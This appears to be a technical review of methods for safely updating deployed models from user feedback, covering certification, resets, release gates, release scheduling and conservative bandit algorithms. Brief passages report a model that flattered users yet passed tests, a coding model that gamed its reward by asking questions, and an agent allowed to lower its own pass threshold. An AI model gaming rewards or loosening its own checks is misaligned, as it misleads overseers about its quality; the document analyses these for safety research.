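The proof covers only the listed states. This is enough in the first task, because the list contains every state where a mistake is possible. The second task has holes in new places, and the certificate does not protect against them. The guarantee also assumes the agent always takes its most likely action. Language models usually sample instead, and a certified model may give an unsafe action almost the same probability as the safe one.

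### Whether certification could reach language models

A complete list of prompts is impractical for a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, whose framework is the basis for SafeAdapt, replace the list with a random sample and a margin of error. For a harm rate checked on N fresh prompts, the margin at 95% confidence is √(ln 20 / 2N). That is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 prompts, and reducing it to 0.01 percentage points would take about 150 million. The result limits only the average harm rate over the mix of prompts the sample is drawn from, so it can miss harm on rare requests, as an average divergence can.

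The looseness of the bounds is a bigger obstacle. Interval propagation assumes that all weights take their worst values at once, and the bounds get looser as a network gets deeper and wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the ranges for early layers of deep networks to shrink until those layers can barely change. They argue that the method could in principle handle models of any size. But in their image experiment with an 18-layer network, training on later tasks changed only the last layer, and for language, they trained classifiers on text representations from existing language models.

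A larger region isn't always more useful, either. In one of their runs, the regions that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early in the search. After that, the region grew mainly along weights that hardly affected the output. If a developer certifies each new task separately, training has to stay inside every region at once, so the room for learning can only shrink.

Certification could still help live systems, but its plausible use is limited to small classifiers, such as one that decides whether an agent's command needs the user's confirmation. A developer could keep training such a classifier within a certified region, but the certificate would no longer apply if the language model that produces its inputs also changed.

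### Collapse without feedback, and what resets do

Some image classifiers keep adapting while in use, without labels or user reactions. In this practice, called test-time adaptation, a model typically trains to be more confident in its own predictions. This helps when fog or blur has lowered its confidence. But when a prediction is wrong, training reinforces the mistake, which then affects later predictions. Eventually the model assigns nearly every image to a few classes. Kongsilp's shopping models declined in a similar way over a year of evaluating their own outputs.

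The simplest remedy is to restore the original weights at fixed intervals, a method from 2023 called RDumb. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reran it alongside their own on long streams of images with slowly changing distortions. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
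| Continuous adaptation | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| With full resets at fixed intervals | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| With partial resets when needed | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

On the hard stream, continuous adaptation did worse than not updating the model at all. Fixed resets helped on all three streams, even though each reset erased everything the model had learned and caused a sharp, temporary drop in performance.

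Lim and colleagues reset only when predictions become unusually concentrated. They average the model's scores over a batch, convert them to probabilities p, and compute Σ p ln p. With 1,000 classes, this is −6.9 when the classes are equally likely and 0 when one class has all the probability. They reset when the value exceeds its moving average. The reset starts with the layers nearest the output, where corruption tends to begin, and includes earlier layers when the excess is larger.

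Both choices improved accuracy. With a stronger starting method that already pulls the weights towards the original after each step, accuracy on one hard stream was 21.4% with the full system, 17.2% with a fixed schedule and 16.0% with full resets. When the distortions changed at irregular times, fixed full resets lowered that method's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%. Lim and colleagues tuned their settings on a small part of the hard benchmark, where they also report the largest gains. On the easy stream in the table, the advantage over fixed resets was under two percentage points.

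In a live loop, users can contradict the model, so these collapse rates don't carry over. Cursor does something similar to the monitor by tracking how often Composer edits code. Resets also limit how far the model can drift from the baseline. If each update moves the model by at most 0.01 in total variation distance, and the model returns to the baseline every 20 updates, its distance from the baseline can't exceed 0.20.

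For image classifiers, needless resets did little harm, and resetting more often even improved accuracy in one test. Users of a coding model, however, would notice losing four days of improvements. A developer can recover some of these improvements by retraining from the baseline on recent data, which removes errors that came from chance or from the model's own earlier mistakes. But if the reward caused the drift, the retrained model will learn the same fault again.

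## Testing a candidate before users see it

Distance limits and resets only restrict how far a model can move, so developers use a gate to check whether a candidate is better than the incumbent. A gate is a test that a candidate must pass before any user receives it. One kind of gate runs the candidate on a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. The other kind uses logs of the incumbent's traffic to estimate how well the candidate would have done with the same users.

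### Fixed test suites

Cursor runs every Composer candidate through a fixed suite of tests. Such tests are quick and repeatable, and they put no user at risk. But they measure only what their designers thought to include, and the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users passed OpenAI's tests before release. The scores are also imprecise. On a suite of 500 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and most single updates change the score by far less than that.

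*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated loop for improving a small deployed model. A large language model agent studies the small model's failures, writes new training data, retrains the small model and tests the result. The new version can be released only if it scores at least 96% on a set of past failures and gets at most two examples wrong that the old version got right.

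The second threshold is two examples, not two percentage points. Atreja and colleagues chose a count because a percentage would allow more regressions on a larger test set. A candidate with exactly two regressions passes under their formula but fails under their description of the training procedure. The agent that trains the candidate may also lower the first threshold when it judges that more training can't fix the remaining failures.

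In one case study, a small model sorted users' requests into 30 categories and got 2,546 of 2,999 right (84.9%). After retraining, it correctly answered 450 of the 453 past failures (99.3%) and 197 of 198 previously correct examples. The agent then added 17 training examples to fix the remaining errors, but the score on past failures fell to 98.5%, so the agent went back to the previous version.

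Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all requests and the second only past failures. The training data also included corrected versions of those failures, so the second figure partly measures how well the model memorised the corrections. The fall to 98.5% is about four examples and could be chance. That version still scored above 96%, and the paper doesn't report how many regressions it had. It was stopped by a separate rule that the agent must undo any change that lowers the score.

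Allowing up to two broken examples out of 198 is also a weak test. An update that breaks 1% of previously correct answers would pass 68% of the time, and one that breaks 3% would pass 6% of the time. Once a candidate passes, the agent repeats the check on the evaluation set from the previous checkpoint. Atreja and colleagues claim that performance therefore never declines from one round to the next, but each round may break two examples, and nobody rechecks the older sets.

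They also ran simulations in which a growing share of the logged data was misleading. On maths problems, the score of a model retrained on all the logged data fell from 71.6% to 64.7% over three rounds, while the score of the agent's model rose from 75.9% to 81.2%. The agent also filtered out misleading examples before training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the gate.

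### Estimating the candidate's score from logs

The second kind of gate uses real requests and real reactions, but users reacted to the incumbent's mix of responses, not the candidate's. Importance weighting corrects for this. It multiplies each logged reward by the candidate's probability of giving that response, q, divided by the incumbent's, p:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [q(yᵢ)/p(yᵢ)] × Rᵢ

A response y appears in the logs with probability p(y), so on average it contributes p(y) × q(y)/p(y) × R(y) = q(y)R(y). The incumbent's probability cancels, and the sum over all responses is the candidate's expected reward.

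In the earlier example of a bug fix, the incumbent edited the code in 50% of sessions and the candidate would do so in 70%. Each logged edit therefore counts 1.4 times. Over 1,000 sessions:

| Response | Sessions | Total reward | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the code | 500 | 200 | 1.40 | 280 |
| Ask a question | 300 | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Explain, no edit | 200 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

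The unweighted average is 230/1,000 = 0.23, the incumbent's score. The weighted average is 0.30, which is the candidate's true score, although no user has seen the candidate.

The method also works for multi-step tasks if the weight covers the whole session. The trust-region estimate was 0.80 for the coding agent that rewrote more files but stopped testing them, which made the agent look like an improvement. Weighting whole sessions gives the correct value, 0.32.

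The developer has to log the incumbent's probability for each response, and the mix of requests has to stay the same. The logs also need to contain every kind of response the candidate might give. If the candidate sometimes deletes files and the incumbent never did, the logs contain no deletions, and the estimate treats them as worth zero. That is cautious when the developer is estimating a reward between 0 and 1, but it counts deletions as harmless when the developer is estimating a rate of harm.

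The estimate also inherits any flaw in the reward signal, so Composer's habit of asking questions would have raised it.

In some fields, developers can avoid weighting. In *InvEvolve*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write rules for restocking a shop. They can test an unused rule on past demand because customers' demand doesn't depend on the rule. They release a new rule only if a confidence interval shows that it is safe relative to a chosen baseline, and otherwise fall back on an existing rule. They warn that performance on past demand may not match performance after release. A chatbot developer can't replay conversations this way, because the logs don't show how a user would have answered a message they never received.

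### Why long responses defeat the estimate

The weight of a response is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose the incumbent chooses between two equally likely tokens at every step, and the candidate prefers one of them by 55% to 45%. Each ratio is then 1.1 or 0.9. After 1,000 tokens, a typical logged response has a weight of about 0.007, although the expected weight is always 1. A few responses with very large weights bring the average up to 1, so the estimate depends on whether the logs happen to contain them.

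The average squared weight measures the damage. In this example it grows by a factor of 0.55²/0.5 + 0.45²/0.5 = 1.01 with each token. A common rule of thumb divides the number of sessions by the average squared weight to find how many ordinary sessions they are worth. The table applies this to choices between two tokens, with different amounts of change per token:

| KL per token | Tokens | Average squared weight | What a million sessions are worth |
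|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4,096 | 2.3 | 440,000 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 55 | 18,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,096 | 3,600 | 280 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | less than one |

The last row is the candidate with the 55% preference. The first row shows that the estimate can still work for a long response if the update is small enough, so a tight limit on each update also makes the candidate easier to test. The third row uses an average that Li and colleagues found sufficient for stable training, but the logs are almost useless at that distance.

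Theocharous and colleagues mostly used a version with lower variance, which multiplies each reward only by the ratios of the steps before it. This version helps when users react throughout a session, as Adobe's customers did by accepting or ignoring a series of recommendations, but it makes no difference when the only reward comes after the last token.

### Requiring a lower bound

If a candidate's estimate is 0.30 and the incumbent's is 0.23, the difference could still be luck. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that limits this risk. The developer chooses a required performance level and an acceptable error rate δ. The algorithm returns a new policy only if the lower confidence bound on its performance reaches the required level, so the chance of returning a policy that performs below that level is at most δ.

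Suppose the required level is 0.23 and δ is 5%, and each session in the bug-fix example earns either 0 or 1. The weighted rewards then have a standard deviation of about 0.56. With 100 sessions, the lower bound is

0.30 − 1.645 × 0.56/√100 ≈ 0.21

and the candidate fails. With 1,000 sessions the bound rises to 0.27 and it passes. The candidate is the same in both cases, and what changed is the amount of evidence. This is the right way round for safety, because a developer with too little data keeps the incumbent.

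The formula assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is doubtful when a few sessions carry huge weights, so Theocharous and colleagues call such bounds only "semi-safe". *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) also reports that the heavy upper tails these weights produce make confidence intervals harder to estimate, but it uses the same kind of bound because it performs well and is quick to compute.

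Bounds without that assumption can be so wide that no candidate passes. When Laroche and colleagues compared this method with baseline bootstrapping, they let it choose among mixtures of the trained policy and the baseline. They used error rates of 0.9 and 1, which they acknowledge give 10% confidence or none. Presumably, stricter settings would have returned the baseline too often for a useful comparison.

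### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

The required level in that method is a fixed number, but a live service usually wants to beat an incumbent whose own score is uncertain. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, put a bound on both sides. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) starts with a trusted system and repeats four steps:

1. Serve one request with the incumbent, and log the response, its probability and the reward.
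2. Train the candidate on this record, with the reward divided by the logged probability.
3. Use the whole log to compute a lower bound on the candidate's average reward and an upper bound on the incumbent's.
4. Release the candidate if its lower bound is at least as high as the incumbent's upper bound.

The margin around each estimate is

7b ln(2/δ)/(3(t − 1)) + √(2 ln(2/δ) × v/(t − 1))

where t is the number of records, v the variance of the weighted rewards, and b the largest reward divided by the smallest logged probability. In the bug-fix example, b is 1/0.20 = 5. With δ = 0.05, SEA would need about 3,500 sessions to release the candidate. The previous rule would need about 170, partly because it treats the incumbent's 0.23 as known and partly because it assumes a bell curve.

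For text, b is the bigger problem. If the incumbent gave each token in a 100-token response a probability of 0.9, the whole response had a probability of about 0.00003. That makes b at least 38,000, and bringing the first term down to 0.1 would take more than three million sessions. SEA suits systems that choose from a short list, such as a classifier or a recommender, much better than systems that write long answers.

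Jagerman and colleagues tested SEA on sorting texts into categories and on ranking search results, using simulated clicks. It never performed worse than the trusted system. With reasonably informative clicks, it learned to rank as well as a method that experimented freely. With nearly random clicks, where the simulated users clicked on 40% of useless results and 60% of perfect ones, SEA held back the new system. This avoided a loss on one dataset, where the freely experimenting method did worse than the trusted system early on. On the other two, SEA never released a new system, while the freely experimenting method improved.

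They also ran a version without the margins, which released any candidate whose estimated reward was higher. It was just as safe in every experiment and often learned faster. After 10,000 rounds of one text task, it had given 1,936 more correct answers than the trusted system would have, compared with 1,083 more for SEA. The experiments show that SEA is safe, but not that its margins were necessary.

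### Whether the guarantee holds over time

Jagerman and colleagues prove that "at any time t" SEA avoids releasing a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ. They set δ to 0.05, so this probability is at least 90%. The remaining 10% is the sum of the 5% failure probabilities of the two bounds.

That guarantee holds at each moment separately, but SEA checks its bounds after every request. For k checks, the same argument gives an upper bound of 2δk on the probability of an error. That bound reaches 100% after ten checks, and the text experiments ran for up to a million rounds. Jagerman and colleagues observed no bad release, so the true error rate was evidently far lower, but the proof doesn't establish a 90% chance that the whole run is safe.

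Thomas and colleagues made a similar mistake in their repeated version. In *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017), Thomas corrected the bound on the chance of an error over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 at 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. Thomas adds that a slightly tighter bound, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, may not apply because the rounds share training data and so aren't independent.

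SEA's second gap is that it tests the candidate on the same log used to train it. If an action earned a few rewards by luck, training makes the action more likely, and the test then counts the same lucky rewards in the candidate's favour. Keeping some sessions out of training and using them only for the test avoids this.

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with a chosen probability, so a developer can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, a 2021 paper from Microsoft, applies this to what it calls gated deployment. The candidate stays in staging while the incumbent serves users, and the developer updates the candidate's bounds as data from the incumbent arrive.

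*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) extends the approach to logs from a system that was changing, which is normal in a live loop. It also gives bounds for the whole distribution of rewards, not just the average. A developer could use these to check whether the worst 1% of sessions would get worse under the candidate.

A confidence sequence stays valid no matter how often a developer checks one candidate, but it doesn't account for testing several candidates, each of which could pass by luck.

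### How errors add up over a year

A developer who tests a candidate every five hours tests about 1,750 a year. If half of them are worse than the current model and 5% of those pass, about 44 bad updates (1,750 × 0.5 × 0.05) would reach users each year. Most would be only slightly worse than the version they replace, because a much worse candidate would rarely pass.

Regulators of medical software face the same problem when a manufacturer keeps submitting modified versions of a model. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) compares rules for automatic approval. In simulations, simple rules often led to "bio-creep", a term from drug testing for a gradual decline across a series of approvals that each looked acceptable. The study proposes controlling the expected number of bad approvals across the series instead of the error rate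 of each test.

To keep that number at one a year, a developer who doesn't know how many candidates are worse has to assume that all of them might be. The chance of passing a worse candidate must then be at most 1 in 1,750, which is about 88 times stricter than 5%. The extra data needed is much more modest. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the number of sessions needed for a margin m is

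n = ln(1/δ)/(2m²)

The error rate appears only inside the logarithm. For a margin of one point, the 5% gate needs about 15,000 sessions and the stricter one about 37,000, or 2.5 times as many.

A service with no planned end date can divide its error allowance so that it never runs out. If the error rate at gate k is 1/(k(k + 1)), the rates never total more than one, however many gates there are. The test at gate 1,750 needs about five times as much data as a test with a 5% error rate.

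Shrinking the margin takes many more sessions than lowering the error rate, because halving the margin quadruples the number of sessions needed. Suppose training raises a model's acceptance rate by 20 points over a year through 1,750 updates, or one every five hours. Each update then adds about 0.011 points. A gate with a margin that small and an error rate of 1 in 1,750 would need about 290 million sessions per update, but even Cursor's Tab handles only about 83 million requests in five hours. If the developer releases weekly instead, each update adds about 0.38 points, and 134,000 sessions per update would keep the expected number of bad updates over the year to one.

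These figures assume that the developer measures rewards directly. With importance weighting, a weight of up to 3 triples the possible range of each reward, which multiplies the number of sessions required by the formula by nine.

When a model is updated every five hours, testing before release therefore can't establish that each update is an improvement. It can catch large failures, but detecting slow declines requires the comparison with a fixed baseline. A developer who wants evidence that every release is an improvement has to release less often.

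### Planning when to release

Zhou and colleagues' scheduling method determines how often to release updates. It fixes the release dates in advance, keeping the expected number of harmful updates within a set limit. Medical device manufacturers may need such a schedule when they agree on future changes with a regulator. Nobody tests the candidate on the release date, so the method's safety depends on waiting until a newer version is likely to be better.

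In an invented example, a developer will train four versions with expected scores of 0.40, 0.44, 0.47 and 0.49. The chance that a newer version is worse than an older one is 30% for neighbours, 15% for versions two steps apart, and 5% for versions three steps apart. Some of the possible schedules are:

| Versions released | Expected harmful updates | Average score over the four periods |
|---|---|---|
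| 1 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 1, 4 | 0.05 | 0.423 |
| 1, 3 | 0.15 | 0.435 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.45 | 0.443 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.90 | 0.450 |

With a budget of 0.2, the best schedule releases version 1 and then version 3. Releasing everything would improve the average score by only 0.015 and would cause six times as many harmful updates.

Real problems have too many schedules to list. With 46 versions there are about 35 trillion, since each version after the first can be released or skipped. Zhou and colleagues represent the problem as a graph, with a point for each version and one for the end of the period. An arrow from version i to version j means that i serves users until j replaces it. Each arrow has a reward, i's expected score times the share of the period it serves, and a risk, the chance that j is worse than i. A schedule is a path from the first point to the last. The risks along a path add up to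 the expected number of times a version is replaced by a worse one, even when those events are related.

A dynamic program then finds the best path by solving small problems first. For each version j and each amount of budget b, it stores the highest reward of any path that reaches j at a cost of at most b:

F(j, b) = max over i of [F(i, b − cost of i→j) + reward of i→j]

The best path to version 3, for example, must come from version 1 or version 2, and the program has already found the best paths to both. Zhou and colleagues round the costs up and the budget down, so rounding can't make an unsafe path look safe. With 46 versions and a budget of one divided into increments of 0.001, the program takes at most about two million steps.

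### Why noisy improvements call for longer waits

Suppose each new candidate improves the score by μ on average, with random variation of σ. After h candidates, the expected improvement has grown to hμ, but the variation only to σ√h. If the changes follow a bell curve, the chance that the newest candidate is worse than the incumbent is

Φ(−μ√h/σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The ratio μ/σ is the signal-to-noise ratio. For a ratio of 0.5, the chance is 31% after one candidate and 1% after 21.

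For long periods, Zhou and colleagues show that the best interval is roughly 2(σ/μ)² × ln(T/ε), where T is the number of candidates and ε is the budget. That formula drops smaller terms that still matter at the scale of a year. The figures below instead come from solving for the shortest regular interval that meets the budget, with 1,750 candidates a year:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Harmful updates allowed per year | Release every |
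|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 21 candidates (4 days) |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 34 candidates (7 days) |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 48 candidates (10 days) |
| 0.25 | 1 | 56 candidates (12 days) |

Releasing every candidate at a ratio of 0.5 would cause about 540 harmful updates a year. Waiting four days reduces that to one a year, and each further tenfold reduction adds only about three days. The waits get long when improvements are noisier, and the ratio was below 0.12 in two of the three simulated settings that Zhou and colleagues used.

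If the ratio changes over time, updating at a regular interval wastes part of the budget. In the setting with the clearest improvements, the planned schedule achieved 82% of the benefit of constant updating with a budget of 0.01, compared with 53% for the best regular interval. The planned schedule was almost certain to score at least as well, because the program searches all schedules, including regular ones, and the same estimates were used to choose and score them.

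### The stroke trial

Zhou and colleagues also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to receive aspirin or not. The policy selects which patients should get aspirin, based on facts such as age, blood pressure and symptoms. Its score is the share of patients who are alive and independent after six months. Zhou and colleagues simulated 500 learning runs by resampling patient records. Each run started with 4,000 records and retrained the policy after every 250 more, which gave 46 versions. They scored each version on 3,857 patients kept out of training.

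Releasing every version led to about 22.5 expected harmful updates out of 45, or half. After the first 4,000 patients, data from another 250 evidently improved the policy too little to outweigh the noise. The program chose to update only when the budget allowed at least 0.432 expected harmful updates, so even a single worthwhile update had about a 43% chance of making the policy worse. With a stricter budget, the best schedule is to keep the first version.

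Zhou and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in these estimates. They used the same scores to choose and judge the schedules, and the 500 runs reused the same patients, so they aren't independent histories. An extended version of the method adds a safety margin to each estimated risk in case it is too low. By their formula, with 500 independent runs and 95% confidence, every update would use at least 0.085 of the budget, even if it did no harm in any run, so a budget of one would allow at most 11 updates.

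A developer of a large language model would struggle to get even that far, because the method estimates the risks from many complete training histories, and no one could repeat a year of live training 500 times.

### What changes when releases shape the data

The assumption that releases don't affect later training data is reasonable for the stroke trial, where the records already existed, but it fails when a model trains on its own live users.

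The failure matters whether the developer holds back releases or makes them. If the developer holds them back, candidates keep training on the incumbent's responses, which become less and less like their own. The average improvement μ is therefore likely to shrink during the wait, and the chance of harm falls more slowly than the formula predicts. If the developer releases a harmful version, its users' reactions train the versions that follow. Those versions may then be more likely to be harmful too, but the costs on the arrows stay as they were when the developer drew up the plan.

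A developer could avoid some of the staleness by collecting a week of data from an unchanged incumbent and training one candidate on all of it. A week holds about 34 five-hour batches, and averaging over that many reduces the noise in the gradient by a factor of nearly six. The candidate would start from on-policy data, and the gate could test it on any of the week's sessions that the developer kept out of training. But improvements that the five-hour loop delivers the same day would take a week to reach users, as would any repair that depends on new training.

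## Limiting losses while the model experiments on users

Logs contain no evidence about responses that the current model never gives, so some users have to receive a new behaviour before anyone can judge it, and it may turn out worse than the old one. Researchers call such trials exploration. A language model explores a little whenever it samples an unlikely response, and more when a developer releases a new version.

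The simplest mathematical model of exploration is the multi-armed bandit. At each interaction, the system picks one of several actions and observes only that action's reward. Ordinary bandit algorithms eventually find the best action, but they experiment most at the start, when they have the least data. Conservative bandit algorithms experiment only while their loss relative to a trusted baseline stays within an agreed limit.

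### The cumulative loss constraint

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They write the limit as

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t, for every t

Here μ(aₛ) is the average reward of the action taken at interaction s, μ₀ is the baseline's average reward, and α is the share of reward the company is willing to lose. Because the limit applies at every t, the company can't lose heavily now and make up for it later. The sum uses average rewards, so an unlucky run of results doesn't count as a violation.

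Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on the average reward of each new action. At each interaction, it does the following:

1. Pick the action with the highest upper bound, since that action could be the best.
2. Add up the reward so far, counting each past experiment at its action's current lower bound and each baseline interaction at μ₀. Then add the lower bound of the action just picked.
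3. If the total is at least (1 − α)μ₀t, take that action. Otherwise, take the baseline action.

Each baseline interaction yields μ₀ but raises the requirement by only (1 − α)μ₀. The difference, αμ₀, adds to a margin that later experiments can use. The confidence bounds are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ, and when they are, the system never breaks the limit.

### How the share of experiments grows

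Suppose the baseline succeeds in 60% of interactions and α is 0.05, so the system has to average at least 0.57 successes per interaction. Each baseline interaction adds 0.03 to the budget. A new action with no record might fail, so trying it uses 0.57. The system can therefore first experiment at the 20th interaction. If it never learned anything about the new actions, 500 of the first 10,000 interactions could be experiments, because the other 9,500 would produce an expected 9,500 × 0.60 = 5,700 successes, exactly the required total.

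Once the new actions have a lower bound λ above zero, the permitted share is 0.03/(0.60 − λ), up to 100%:

| Lower bound on the new actions | Share of interactions that may be experiments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.30 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 30% |
| 0.57 or more | 100% |

Now suppose there is one new action with a true success rate of 65%, and its observed results match that rate. The simplest confidence interval that Wu and colleagues propose extends √(2 ln(m³/δ)/m) on each side of the observed average after m tries. With δ = 0.05, the system tries the new action for the 500th time at about interaction 4,100 instead of 10,000. After about 8,000 interactions, including about 2,600 tries of the new action, each try raises the lower bound enough to allow the next, and the system no longer needs the baseline. If the new action is exactly as good as the baseline, this happens after about 40,000 interactions.

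### What caution costs

Regret is the reward lost compared with always using the best policy. With K new actions and n interactions, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with n. Ordinary UCB, which has no safety limit, already has the first term. The constraint adds the second. Going from 10,000 interactions to a million multiplies the first term by a little over ten and barely changes the second. Halving α doubles the second and leaves the first alone.

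A cruder method is to serve only the baseline until the budget can cover all the losses that ordinary learning might cause. This can multiply the total regret by a factor on the order of 1/(αμ₀), which is 33 in the example. Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than theirs under the same limit. In their simulations, with a baseline at 0.5 and one better action at 0.6, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB.

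### Decisions that depend on the user

The best action for a recommender is rarely the same for every user. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2017) describes each pairing of user and action with d numbers, called features, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown but the same for all users, so one user's reaction is evidence about how others will react.

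The CLUCB algorithm keeps a set of all the weights that fit the data reasonably well. It picks the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set, then checks the constraint under the least favourable ones. The baseline may choose different actions for different users, and the constraint compares CLUCB with the baseline on the same sequence of users.

The regret again has two parts. The part due to the constraint no longer grows with time, because CLUCB falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times. When the baseline may already be the best choice, the proven limit is about 114d²c²/(αr)² baseline interactions, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features, r is the baseline's lowest expected reward, and c depends on the noise and the size of the weights. With ten features, c = 1 and αr = 0.03, the limit is nearly 13 million interactions,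 or three and a half years of requests for a service that receives 10,000 a day.

### Less waste in CLUCB2

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that the earlier algorithms stay with the baseline much longer than the constraint requires. They propose CLUCB2, which makes two changes. (Kazerouni and colleagues had used the same name for a version of CLUCB that estimates the baseline's reward.)

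The older methods use a worst-case estimate for every action at once, although it is very unlikely that luck inflated the results of all of them. One change in CLUCB2 is to add up the rewards that the experiments actually earned and subtract a single margin for luck. Suppose a system has tried ten new actions 50 times each, with 325 successes in total. With so few tries, the lower bound on a typical action's success rate is zero, so Conservative UCB credits the 500 experiments with no successes. Under the same noise assumptions, the single margin is about 140, which leaves 185 guaranteed successes. In the running example, the loss limit would allow those 500 experiments within about 3,800 interactions instead of 10,000.

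CLUCB2 also changes how the action is chosen. If the most promising action fails the check, the older methods use the baseline. CLUCB2 instead checks all the actions and takes the most promising one that passes, so it can often learn something from an interaction in which the older methods would have used the baseline.

Garcelon and colleagues simulated 70 problems with ten actions each and reported the one where their method had the smallest advantage. Even there, regret was 51% lower than with the older method. The new accounting alone reduced regret by 43%, and the new way of choosing actions alone reduced it by 12%. In problems with 100 features, regret fell by 38%, almost entirely because of the new way of choosing actions.

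In another test, which used ratings of 40 jokes by 19,181 people, CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB. But the system learned each person's taste from scratch over 100,000 recommendations, far more than anyone would actually use, so the result is little guide to how users would fare in their first few dozen.

### Tasks with many steps

Returning to the baseline restores normal service at once in a bandit problem, but it may not in a longer task, because the baseline may have to work with a file that an experiment has corrupted.

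*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the constraint to such tasks. It compares the expected total reward of the sequence of policies used so far with that of the baseline run from the start. The algorithm learns a model of the environment and uses it to make a pessimistic estimate of the reward from each past policy. Before running a new policy, it also checks how badly that policy could do over its whole run.

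In this setting, the number of steps that the system spends on the baseline can grow with the square root of the total number of steps, whereas in the bandit problem it stays roughly constant. The proof assumes that the system can get from any situation to any other, whatever policy it follows. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover permanent damage, which is often what a developer of agents most wants to prevent.

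The test was a simulated stock-control problem with room for six items. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. The conservative algorithm never exceeded the loss limit, while the unrestricted one often did early on, especially when the limit was tight.

A language model can encounter far too many possible situations for a model of this kind. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2021) and *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) look for ways to do without one. The importance weights in the 2021 method work poorly for long responses, as they do when a developer tests a candidate on old logs.

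### Neural networks instead of weighted sums

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, drop the assumption that rewards are a weighted sum of features. A neural network predicts the loss from each action, and the system usually takes the action with the lowest predicted loss but sometimes tries another. With K actions, the system chooses an action whose predicted loss is g above the lowest with probability 1/(K + γg), and the action with the lowest predicted loss gets the remaining probability. A larger γ makes the system try other actions less often. With three actions, γ = 20 and predicted losses of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, the probabilities are 72%, 20% and 8%. If the chosen action fails the safety check, the system takes the baseline action.

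The part of the regret due to the constraint now grows with the logarithm of time. The safety check is also very cautious at first. When δ is 0.05, it adds a margin of at least 16√(5.4m) to the predicted cost of m experiments. Until nearly 1,400 experiments have been run, this margin is larger than the cost would be if all of them had failed.

Deb and colleagues tested two versions on public classification datasets, where the system had to guess the class of each example. Over 5,000 rounds, both had lower regret than the linear method and stayed within the limit, which versions without a safety check sometimes broke. The baseline always guessed the same class, so it was much weaker than a product that users already rely on.

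One safeguard limits the system's total cost to (1 + α) times the baseline's. When the baseline is reliable, this is far stricter than a limit on reward with the same α. If the baseline succeeds 99.9% of the time and α is 0.05, the reward limit lets failures rise from 0.1% to 5.1%, while the cost limit lets them rise only to 0.105%. A developer whose main concern is rare harm should therefore count harms directly.

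### Fewer changes of policy

The algorithms described so far may change their policy after every interaction, but in a live loop, a new policy can require a new release with its own tests. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) proposes Safe Phased Elimination (SafePE), an algorithm that changes policy far less often.

It works in phases with a target precision ε:

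1. Plan how often to use each remaining action, so that the least-used one gets as many tries as possible. The plan's average reward must stay above the limit even if every new action is at its lower bound.
2. Carry out the plan in blocks, with the baseline's share first, so that the budget exists before the experiments use it.
3. Drop any new action whose estimated reward is at least 2ε below the best. Then halve ε and plan again with the new estimates.

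Each phase of SafePE needs more data than the last, so it has few phases. With ten new actions, it changes policy at most about 230 times in a million interactions and 340 times in a billion. Its worst-case regret is of the same order as Conservative UCB's, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The planning step improves on the common practice of mixing the baseline with random choices. Suppose the baseline uses three actions 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and the new plan must keep at least 80% of the baseline's reward, whatever reward each action brings. Mixing in as much random choice as this limit allows would use the rarest action 20.5% of the time. Zhu and Kveton's plan uses the actions 26%, 26% and 48% of the time, so it collects more data on the rarest action while meeting the same limit.

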